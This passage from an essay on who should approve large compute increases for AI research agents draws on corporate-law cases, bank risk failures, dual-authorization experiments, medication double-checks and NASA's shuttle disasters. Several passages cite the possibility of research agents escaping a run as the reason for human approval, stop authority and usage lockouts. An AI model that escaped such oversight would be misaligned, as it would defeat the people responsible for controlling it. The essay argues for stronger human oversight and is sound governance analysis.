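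Blue Bell's directors argued that state and federal inspectors already checked the company's plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court rejected this argument because complying with regulations doesn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety. The court let the claim proceed. By the same reasoning, an AI company's directors could not rely entirely on the outside auditors that the White House Accord requires.

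In 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn reached a similar result in a case against Boeing's directors, brought after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that managers had no duty to report safety problems to them. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity and litigation problem. Directors can breach their duty by never setting up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring a clear warning, and Zurn found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged both. The parties settled before trial.

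Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors. The board was discussing safety at every meeting by January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 in flight because workers had failed to replace four bolts. Shareholders sued again, but Zurn dismissed the claims in *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) because the directors had a working reporting system and had not ignored it in bad faith. A separate federal suit over the company's disclosures continues, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

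In 2022 and 2023, directors learned from the reports that workers were sometimes wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that management's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn found no bad faith in the directors' leaving management to keep working on the problem. A board can therefore receive plenty of accurate information and meet its legal duty without preventing an accident.

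Courts require boards to have a reporting system, not to approve each operation, partly because a board could never approve everything at a company like Boeing, which had more than 150,000 employees. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess business decisions in hindsight. Zurn distinguished business risks, on which directors have wide discretion, from violations of the law, which they may not knowingly allow. Boeing's production targets were business decisions, even though the shareholders claimed the company could not meet them safely.

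A tenfold increase in compute for research agents would probably count as a business decision too. That might change if the run broke the company's own safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. But those frameworks do not specify who approves compute. A board could therefore satisfy Delaware law without hearing about the 20,000 GPUs, if it had made a good-faith effort to learn about the company's critical risks.

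### Two proposals that go further

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose that a board make decisions as well as receive reports. Their plan for governing internal deployment has two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each highly advanced model before the company used it, set access restrictions and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, consult outside experts if unsure, and make the final decision. If it approved the model, it would also write the policy on who could use it and for what.

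Like the labs' own rules, this one covers the use of a model, not the amount of compute. A team could therefore go from 2,000 GPUs to 20,000 without asking again, unless the policy limited how much it could use. Such a limit would be easy to add. Stix and colleagues suggest usage limits, dashboards that track usage against them, and automatic lockouts for violations.

The overseeing board is separate from the company's board of directors. Stix and colleagues would fill it with independent experts appointed by the company, or eventually with government officials. These people might judge an AI model better than most directors could, but they could not dismiss the CEO, so the main argument for seeking the directors' approval would not apply. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an external board may fail if others can disband it or overrule its decisions.

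Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, ties a board's authority to compute. The proposal is for a US government project, not a company, and assumes the government has taken control of developing AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). Technical teams would report to the board and other leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a set list, and each time effective compute grew by a certain amount.

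Hastings-Woodhouse cites AI companies' safety frameworks as precedents for the compute trigger. At various times, these frameworks required new tests after effective compute had grown twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. A team that reported at every doubling would report three times during a tenfold increase, compared with once if it reported at every fourfold increase.

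Congress would give this board binding authority. The board would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new compute threshold or use an existing model for certain kinds of research. A supermajority would also have to approve a model's progress at several checkpoints, after the technical team had argued that it was safe to continue. One checkpoint comes before a model gets access to more "computational resources", which describes the 20,000-GPU request almost exactly. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, a five-member board would need four votes, so any two members could block approval.

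Stopping a run would be much easier than approving one. Under the proposal, any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt through a designated contact, and increasingly senior people would have to agree to keep the pause in place. If lower levels could not resolve the concern, the board would decide whether to resume the run. This way, directors would not have to act within minutes, and managers could not end a disputed pause by themselves.

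A company could copy much of this design, but it would have more trouble copying the conditions Hastings-Woodhouse assumes. A single national project has no domestic competitor that might overtake it while the board deliberates, and its board would get its authority from Congress instead of from the organisation it supervises. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects that it will be possible to train some very advanced models before anyone can make a watertight safety argument for them. Pauses would then be likely, and a company's directors would have to impose them while rivals kept training.

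### Would expert directors refuse more often?

A common objection is that directors don't know enough about AI. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose experts, but warns that experience in machine learning is not enough. The proposal cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk.

Evidence from banking suggests another problem. Expert directors may understand a risk well and still approve it. A 2014 study of US banks by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the years before the 2008 crisis, as measured by both balance sheets and market prices. There was weak evidence that these banks also performed better before the crisis, and strong evidence that they performed worse during it.

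Minton and colleagues found that the results were not explained by powerful CEOs choosing experts who would approve whatever they wanted. They concluded that the experts had probably supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. The study can't fully establish causation, because a bank planning complicated investments might recruit directors who understood them. It also doesn't imply that an AI company should prefer ignorant directors, who would have to rely on what executives told them.

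A knowledgeable board may not be a cautious one. A director who understands AI research can see the dangers of running ten times as many agents, but can also see how far ahead of competitors they might put the company. If the director's job is to serve shareholders, expertise may make approval more likely.

The board's instructions matter as well as its members' qualifications. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board decide, as far as possible, only whether a model is technically safe, and let others decide how to use it strategically. A company could similarly tell a committee to judge only the risk to the public, and leave executives to decide whether a safe run was worth $30 million. The two questions would overlap in practice, as Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, because fear of a competitor can change how much risk people will accept.

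### How long a request would wait

If a board meets every 13 weeks and requests arrive at random times, a request can wait up to 13 weeks, and the average wait is six and a half weeks. If directors need the papers two weeks before they meet, the average rises to eight and a half.

The 20,000-GPU run would take only three weeks, so the team would typically wait more than twice as long for permission as it needed for the work. The request would also become out of date. At October's pace, the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents would roughly double in six and a half weeks, so the run could compare quite differently with normal use by the time the directors met.

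Meeting more often would shorten the wait. Boeing's safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. If those meetings had been evenly spaced, a request would have waited about three weeks on average. The actual average would have been longer because the spacing was uneven, with three meetings in one week after the panel blew off. Meetings that close together help few teams, since more requests arrive during long gaps than during short ones.

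Directors also have limited attention. In the second Boeing case, shareholders needed 95 pages to recount the warnings they saw in three years of reports to the board and its committees. Zurn concluded that much of the reporting had nothing to do with the accident. If an AI company's directors had to read every sizeable compute plan, they could easily miss an important one.

A board that approves many runs may also become worse at overseeing them. If agents escaped from a run the directors had approved, the directors would have to investigate their own decision. They can be more critical of an executive's decision.

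### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

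The directors had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If a board isn't told about a major product before launch, it is unlikely to be told when a research team gets new GPUs.

The episode did not directly test whether a board can refuse a dangerous run. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Refusing a compute request is also much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, and hardly anyone would resign because one team was limited to 2,000 GPUs.

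Still, the board's power to refuse a run depends partly on its power to dismiss the CEO. If a CEO went ahead with a run that the board had refused, the directors would have to remove the CEO or give in, and a CEO with the staff's support might expect them to give in. The directors would be in a stronger position if the company's software could not release the GPUs without their approval, but they would still depend on engineers to keep that restriction in place.

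Supporters of board approval could conclude from OpenAI's experience that directors who may have to refuse a CEO need their own sources of information and the ability to explain their decision to the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a separate team estimate the risk at each checkpoint and report to the board. At a company, such a team would be most useful if the CEO could not appoint its members, cut its budget or edit its reports.

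### Who can replace Anthropic's directors

A board's independence also depends on who chooses its members. Fortune described Anthropic's arrangement in October 2026, when the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the directors. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

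Public shareholders therefore have almost no control, which could make it easier for directors to refuse a profitable run. Investors could sell their shares in protest, but neither they nor Dario Amodei alone could vote out the board majority that the trust elects. If Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the RSO appointed in 2024, were the two approvers, both approvals would come from the co-founders who hold the controlling share. The trust-elected majority could judge the request more independently.

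The co-founders can give away most of their shares without losing this control. It ends only after fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date but can be amended. The directors' security therefore depends partly on how hard it would be to amend that power, and on whether the trustees would support directors who had angered the founders.

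Personal ties could also weaken the directors' independence. In the Blue Bell case, as Willkie notes, the court held that any realistic view of independence must take friendships into account. A trustee or director who owns no stock might still find it hard to refuse a founder they have known for years.

Secure seats would not necessarily have saved OpenAI's board in 2023. The board governed a nonprofit, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. The directors failed to remove Sam Altman because most employees wanted him back, and the company could hardly have operated without them. Anthropic's structure protects its board better against investors than against a staff revolt.

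### Ceilings and exceptions

A board could control how much compute a project uses without approving every large run, by setting a ceiling and letting others approve anything below it. For example, Boeing's shareholders accused its directors of approving overly ambitious production schedules, not of failing to approve individual planes. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration also used a ceiling, effectively limiting production of the model to 38 a month.

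The board might set a limit of 5 million GPU-hours for any project whose agents run on an unreleased model. The research team's first run, which used about 1 million, would not need the directors' attention. The new request for 10 million would need the board to approve an exception. The limit would have to cover related runs together, or the team could submit ten requests for 1 million GPU-hours each. Directors would also need to review the limit regularly as algorithms improved.

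A small committee could decide exceptions without waiting for the full board. Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the 2024 accident, and its reporting system was designed to alert directors to significant safety incidents within 24 hours of the company learning of them, or as soon as practicable. This shows that outside directors can meet quickly, at least in an emergency, but not that they can judge a complicated plan at that speed. The committee's regular meetings also had not prevented the accident.

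Compute requests would at least give the committee something definite to decide. Its members could receive the research team's plan, security's findings and an independent risk estimate, and meet within two or three days. If they could not meet, the team would stay under the ceiling. Anyone with stop authority could still halt a run without consulting the committee.

This arrangement would also leave the rest of the board free to oversee the committee. Directors who had not approved the run could ask internal audit whether the team had followed the plan and whether the committee had ever refused a request. If the committee approved exceptions every week, the full board would need to find out whether the ceiling was too low or the committee was too lenient.

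## Does a second approver catch what the first would miss?

The cases for security, executives and the board all depend on the assumption that harm is less likely when a team needs someone else's agreement to get more compute. Banks have long relied on the same assumption. A trading desk uses the bank's capital much as a research team uses GPUs, and a risk limit caps how much the desk could lose. The desk is supposed to get permission from someone outside it before going over that limit.

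Three famous losses, at Barings, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, led to detailed inquiries into why that didn't work. The cases are a biased sample, since nobody holds an inquiry into a loss that a refusal prevented. They can show how a second approver fails, but not how often. (Studies that compare banks with stronger and weaker chief risk officers avoid this problem.)

### Barings, 1995

In 1992, Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, part of Britain's oldest merchant bank. He also ran the back office that processed his own trades. He bet on the direction of Japanese markets and hid his losses in secret accounts. Managers in London thought he was exploiting small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carries little risk.

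The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) contains the findings of Britain's official inquiry. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarised them for Parliament the same day it was published. According to Hansard (1995), the hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994.

Most of the cash Leeson needed came from London, where staff sent it without independently checking his requests or comparing them with his known trades. They generally believed that Barings was lending the money to clients, but the credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. Comparing the loans with the clients' collateral would have raised doubts, because Barings was apparently lending more than £300 million against about £31 million.

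In August 1994, the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but management didn't do it. Around the end of the year, senior managers wanted the supposed client loans reconciled with the accounts. The Independent reported that they gave the follow-up work to a regional operations director and Leeson himself.

*Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1995) reports that Barings had sent Singapore twice the group's capital by late February 1995. A quarter of the eventual losses came on a single day. Losses reached £827 million by February 27, and closing Leeson's remaining positions brought the total to £927 million.

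There was no separate approver in Singapore. People in London could have refused to send the money, but they treated each request as a routine payment. They had received much of the information they needed. The Singapore government's inspectors found that Baring Securities, another company in the group, had received details of the daily payments the exchange demanded on Leeson's trades, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

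An AI company could avoid this failure more easily. The software that assigns jobs to GPUs can count GPU-hours without relying on the research team's reports, so a team could hardly hide a cluster ten times too large, though it could more easily mislabel what the jobs were for. The closest equivalent to Leeson would be a research lead who could both raise the team's allotment and edit its job records.

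### JPMorgan, 2012

JPMorgan had the separate risk staff that Barings lacked. Its Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits and held a portfolio of bets on whether companies would repay their debts. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

One of the bank's main limits used value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. In January, the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase to $140 million until the end of the month. They expected a new model to lower the office's value at risk.

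The office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million overnight, although its trades had not become safer. A modeller inside the office had built the new model, and a separate review group had approved it. JPMorgan's task force later found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the reviewers.

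The temporary increase expired on schedule, but by then the office no longer needed it. The traders kept adding to their positions, and between January and April the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The traders also began reporting more favourable prices for their holdings, and the staff who checked those prices accepted nearly all of them. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

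JPMorgan had several separate approvers, but the most senior ones were badly informed. Dimon and Hogan relied on a figure from a model that the office's own staff had built, and the reviewers missed an error in it. Risk staff lower down knew about the breaches, so the failure was partly unwillingness to act.

This applies quite well to compute, because a research team can also change how its use is measured. A team might stop counting inference, or switch to a unit in which new chips count for less, and either change could be reasonable. But if a request for 20,000 GPUs shrinks to the equivalent of 9,000 the week after the team adopts a new unit, the approver should ask for both figures. A company could require teams to report under both the old and new measures for several months before the new one counts towards any limit.

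### Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2021

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a committee of its directors, describes the most discouraging of the three cases. The directors found no fraud by the bank's staff. The risk systems identified the danger, and the people responsible for acting on it knew about it for a year.

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid it the gains on certain shares and it paid Credit Suisse any losses. Archegos also left a deposit, called margin, in case it couldn't pay. In 2019, it persuaded the bank to cut the standard margin on its swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. The deposit on $100 million of swaps fell from $20 million to $7.5 million, so Archegos took on many more swaps.

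Two teams watched the risk. One belonged to the business that earned money from Archegos, and a former salesman who had covered Archegos for years led that team from early 2020. The other team, Credit Risk Management, was independent of the business and set the limits.

By August 2020, one measure of what Archegos might cost the bank was almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Staff had come to distrust that measure after its method changed. A second measure, the estimated loss in a severe market crash, was more than three times its $250 million limit. The business argued for a gentler test called "Bad Week". The independent team agreed to use it, but even on that test Archegos was at nearly twice the limit.

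In September, a new committee of senior executives discussed Archegos but set no deadline for fixing the breaches, and didn't discuss it again for almost six months. Early in 2021, the independent team lowered Archegos's credit rating while raising both limits, to $50 million and $500 million.

That February, engineers calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading to its swaps would require another $3 billion of margin. The directors found no evidence that the business gave the independent team this number. The business's risk head asked for more forgiving rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the resulting proposal and cancelled calls about it.

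Around the same time, the two teams agreed to a simple dual-authorization rule that no money should go to Archegos unless both approved. Between March 11 and March 19, Archegos asked for $2.4 billion of its excess margin back, and both teams approved the payments. Archegos defaulted a week later, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

The bank could have demanded more margin on three days' notice, but it was afraid of losing the client, and the independent team had come to share that fear. Its staff wrote that a sudden increase could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". The second approver was therefore unwilling to press for more margin, although it also lacked some important information. A junior analyst on that team warned that the business's risk staff were too weak to resist the salespeople. The analyst's supervisor agreed, but they accepted assurances that things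 were improving.

A research team, like a client, can leave. If a rival lab would happily hire some of the people asking for 20,000 GPUs, an approver may worry more about annoying them than about a missing page in their monitoring plan.

Compute is easier to control in one respect. Archegos could exceed its limits without making a trade, because the value of its existing positions moved with the market. A team's GPU allotment stays at 2,000 until somebody changes it, and software can refuse the 2,001st. But the banks could estimate their potential losses in dollars every day, and nobody has a comparable daily figure for the danger from a group of research agents. An approver who hesitates will therefore find it even easier to explain a warning away.

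### Two officials and a bribe

Experiments can isolate the effect of adding a second person, which case histories can't, but they use small stakes and artificial situations. The most relevant experiments are about the "four-eyes principle", the usual name for dual authorization in anti-corruption work. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in Munich.

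One participant played a client and could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenters tripled. An official who accepted then chose whether to do the client a favour. The favour gave the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The neutrally worded instructions never mentioned corruption. The same people played together for ten rounds, so officials who returned favours could hope for more bribes.

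In some groups, one official decided alone. In others, two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute before making a final choice. If they never agreed, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

If two officials had each independently gone along with a deal 25 percent of the time, both would have agreed to only about 6 percent of deals. The results were very different:

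| Who decided | Share of possible deals that ended in corruption |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the tripled bribe | 42% |

When the two officials disagreed at first, the corrupt side usually won despite the veto, in 73 percent of disagreements when each official received the full amount and in 53 percent when they split it. Only about one in eight of their statements mentioned harm to others. When someone did mention it, a reply about future earnings followed more than three-quarters of the time, and 82 percent of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

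Schikora concluded that pairs were better than individuals at working out how to profit from bribes. Pairs turned down small bribes more often and rewarded large ones more reliably, so clients learned to pay more.

Discussion explains only part of this. By Schikora's figures, if an initial refusal by either official had been final, corrupt deals would have made up 22 to 24 percent of the total, much lower than 42 to 47 percent but no better than one official alone. By the later rounds, many pairs had presumably settled on a strategy and no longer needed to talk. The calculation also assumes that officials would have made the same first choices under a stricter rule.

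These results come from only 28 pairs of officials, and both members of every pair profited from the bribe, so the experiment provides little evidence about an approver with nothing to gain. It applies much less well to a security officer than to a head of research who reviews a research lead's compute request when the same breakthrough would help both their careers.

Later evidence is mixed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the rule to the people offering the bribe. It made no difference when they played once, but bribes fell when they played repeatedly. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, includes the four-eyes principle among six examples when discussing anti-corruption measures that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. The experiments don't justify abandoning the rule, but they are good evidence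 that requiring a second approver can fail even when that person has a veto.

### Double-checking medicines

Most people who approve compute would be honest and looking for mistakes. Hospitals have more experience with this kind of checking, and many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them.

A 1992 trial by Kruse and colleagues on Australian geriatric wards compared one nurse giving medicines with two. With two nurses, the error rate fell 29 percent, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 double checks. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara found no other randomised clinical trial for their 2012 systematic review and concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute double-checking.

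The evidence had hardly improved by 2020, when Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double-checking. They rated three as good quality, and only one of those linked the practice to fewer errors. None of the 13 measured whether it reduced harm to patients.

A simulation gives a better idea of what a second nurse can catch. Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks and planted two errors. With double checks, all the pairs noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54 percent with single checks. Nurses could detect the wrong dose only by calculating the right one from the patient's weight, and even with double checks they caught it only 33 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent with single checks. With so few pairs, the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance.

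In a compute plan, an inflated GPU count is harder for a second approver to catch than internet access for the agents, because finding it means redoing the team's calculation. In the same way, a wrong dose is harder to catch than a wrong vial when checking medication.

In practice, the second nurse rarely checks a dose independently. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital that required double checks for 3,563 of them. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases. In 3,296, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose and asking for confirmation. The remaining checks were incomplete or never happened.

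Westbrook and colleagues found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors when the hospital required the check. When nurses double-checked by choice, the odds of an error were about 30 percent lower. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, so the extra check may not explain the whole difference. But someone who asks for a second opinion because something looks odd probably also listens to the answer.

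A nurse may do dozens of medication checks in a shift and find nothing wrong, which makes it hard to stay alert. A company might approve only a few tenfold compute increases a month, and each reviewer could spend days on one. The hospital evidence therefore applies more closely to a manager who clears a long queue of small requests than to someone reviewing these large increases.

### How two checks can be worse than one

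Suppose a research team catches 80 percent of the serious flaws in its own plans, and a second reviewer who works from the original data catches half of those the team misses. Then 10 percent of flaws get through instead of 20. A reviewer who sees only the team's summary might catch a tenth of the missed flaws, so 18 percent would get through.

Now suppose the team becomes less careful because it knows that someone else will look, and catches only 60 percent of flaws. With the good reviewer, 20 percent get through, the same share as when the team checked its work alone. With the reviewer who reads the summary, 36 percent do. These figures are invented, but they show that a small drop in care can cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer.

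Credit Suisse's traders denied any responsibility for credit risk, skipped the checks they should have made before trading and relied entirely on the risk staff inside the business. Two executives jointly ran the division, and neither believed that the American swaps business was theirs to manage. Similarly, nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities at any point in 1994.

Copying also does damage by making a weak check look strong. JPMorgan's records would have shown that a model review group and the bank's two most senior risk-takers had all been involved in the January decisions. Anyone counting signatures would have felt reassured, but much of what the approvers knew came from the same office, so their approvals were worth little more than that office's own opinion.

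Schikora's officials show that a second approver who checks properly can still collude with the first when both have the same reason to say yes. Collusion can develop without a secret agreement, in an ordinary conversation where one person has a doubt, the other has a good argument about what they both stand to gain, and the meeting is about to end.

### What the second approver needs

For the 20,000-GPU request, the approver's staff should make their own estimate before they read the team's. They could pull the job logs for the first three weeks directly from the cluster and work out how many GPU-hours the experiment needs and which systems its agents have reached. If they estimate 3 million GPU-hours and the team has asked for 10,080,000, they can ask the team to explain the difference, and the team may well have a good answer. This is more work than reading a summary, which is a reason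 to reserve it for large requests.

Separate information also has to be recent. Credit Suisse's risk committees saw data that were four to six weeks old. With that delay, the three-week run would be over before an approver learned what the agents did on the first day.

The approver should not benefit from the run in the same way as the team. Independence on an organisation chart is not enough, because Credit Suisse's independent risk team still argued on a client's behalf. It would help if each approver had to record a verdict before discussing the request with anyone. It would also help if any written refusal that was reversed after a later conversation went to a third person, and the approver had to explain the change. Schikora's pairs could change their minds in private. An approver who has to explain the change can still make it for a good reason, but not merely to avoid an awkward meeting.

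Approvers also need time. Senior staff at Credit Suisse had so many roles and reports that they struggled to take in the information, like the overloaded executives in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Finally, a refusal has to change what happens. At Credit Suisse, breaching a limit mostly led to discussions. After Archegos defaulted, the bank imposed strict deadlines for fixing breaches, and its directors recommended that staff "treat limits as limits". Its swap desk had already shown in 2020 that the bank could refuse Archegos, when it repeatedly declined to trade certain shares at the existing margin. But the desk could refuse by doing nothing, whereas the risk team had to start a difficult conversation with an important client.

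An AI company can make refusing compute equally easy. It can return the allotment to 2,000 GPUs at the end of each week unless the approver renews the increase. An approver who has doubts, or hasn't had time to look, can then let the increase lapse without confronting anyone, and the team has to come back and make its case.

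## Does a reviewer stay independent when the schedule is at stake?

Credit Suisse's risk team belonged to a separate department and still gave way, because it was afraid of losing a client. At an AI company, the pressure would more often come from a schedule. If a reviewer holds up the 20,000-GPU run for two weeks, a model may come out late, and everyone waiting for it will know who held it up. Some of the best evidence on how reviewers behave under that pressure comes from NASA, which lost two space shuttles after engineers had raised the right concern.

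### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning in freezing weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the rockets' joints. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. On the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at 53°F, more soot had got past them than on any other flight.

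The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes a conference call that began at 8:45 the evening before the launch. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, said he couldn't recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto.

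NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the engineers' reading of the data and objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

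Lund later explained the change of mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready, but that night it somehow took on the job of proving that they would fail, and it couldn't. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get better data on how cold affected the seals. A security reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Nobody can prove in advance that a particular group of agents will escape, so a reviewer who accepts that burden will approve nearly everything.

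Those involved disagreed about how much pressure there was. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking, Hardy thought the discussion was fairly normal, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

The engineers' objection also never reached the people in charge of the launch. Around midnight, Mulloy and his boss phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the argument they had just had, because Mulloy thought it was settled and belonged at his own level. Aldrich also didn't know that Mulloy had placed a launch restriction on the same seals in 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row. The launch director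 testified that NASA would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation.

### Columbia's missing photographs

After the Challenger accident, the investigating commission recommended a safety office that reported to the head of NASA and was independent of the programs it checked. NASA created the office within months, but those programs still funded most safety staff, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Government auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. By 2003, the shuttle program was deciding how much safety work to buy from NASA's centers. One official held four safety roles at different levels of the agency and was expected to assess their own work independently.

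NASA was also short of time. It had committed to launching a major section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and by December 2002 it had used up all the slack in the schedule. In October 2002, insulating foam came off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit a booster. Managers classified this as less serious than earlier losses of the same kind, and set a deadline for dealing with it after the next launch.

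On January 16, 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, was also responsible for preparing a later launch. If NASA decided the foam was a safety problem, its rules would delay that launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next flight, not the one in progress.

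Engineers and their managers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, which the military could have taken from the ground or from orbit. On the seventh day of the flight, NASA cancelled within 90 minutes of asking, when the Defense Department had already started preparing to take them. Ham had been trying to find out who wanted the pictures, but the requests had come through unofficial channels. The engineers took the cancellation as a final refusal.

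Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, heard about the possible request that day and left the decision to the shuttle's managers. A week later, another senior official accepted an offer of military pictures, but only if taking them didn't interfere with anything else. No pictures were taken. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing its seven astronauts. The investigators judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

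Engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe, but this time managers had also denied them the evidence they needed. A person reviewing compute requests could have the same problem if the research team controls the job logs, or if an executive has to agree before anyone tests the agents' environment. The reviewer could then have the power to refuse a request but lack the information to decide whether to refuse it.

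O'Connor's behaviour is also a warning about reporting lines. Because the safety office was at headquarters, O'Connor could go to the head of the agency without going through the shuttle program. But O'Connor's staff depended on the program for money and often for technical analysis, and they were mostly silent in meetings about the foam.

### An authority with its own money

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving control of technical standards from the shuttle program to an independent technical authority. Only that authority could set or waive the standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick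 reported for Flightglobal. The board wanted a detailed plan for the change before shuttles flew again, followed by annual reports to Congress.

Two of the board's models were the US Navy's reactor program and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks the Air Force's rockets before launch. The Navy program had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Rockets the corporation checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Some of that gap is probably due to differences in the rockets and in how much the customers would spend. The board also chose organisations that were already famous for safety, so we can't tell from its comparison how often similar arrangements fail.

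NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer, and a task group that monitored the shuttle's return to flight concluded that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a report carried by SpaceRef. But seven members of the group wrote separately that unrealistic launch dates had continued to distort the work. In 2006, NASA split the authority into branches for engineering, safety and health. Their staff mostly reported through NASA's field centers rather than the programs they reviewed, and could take a disagreement as far as the agency's administrator.

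The new arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam could still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a delay would have squeezed later flights into less time. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the decision because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight went safely.

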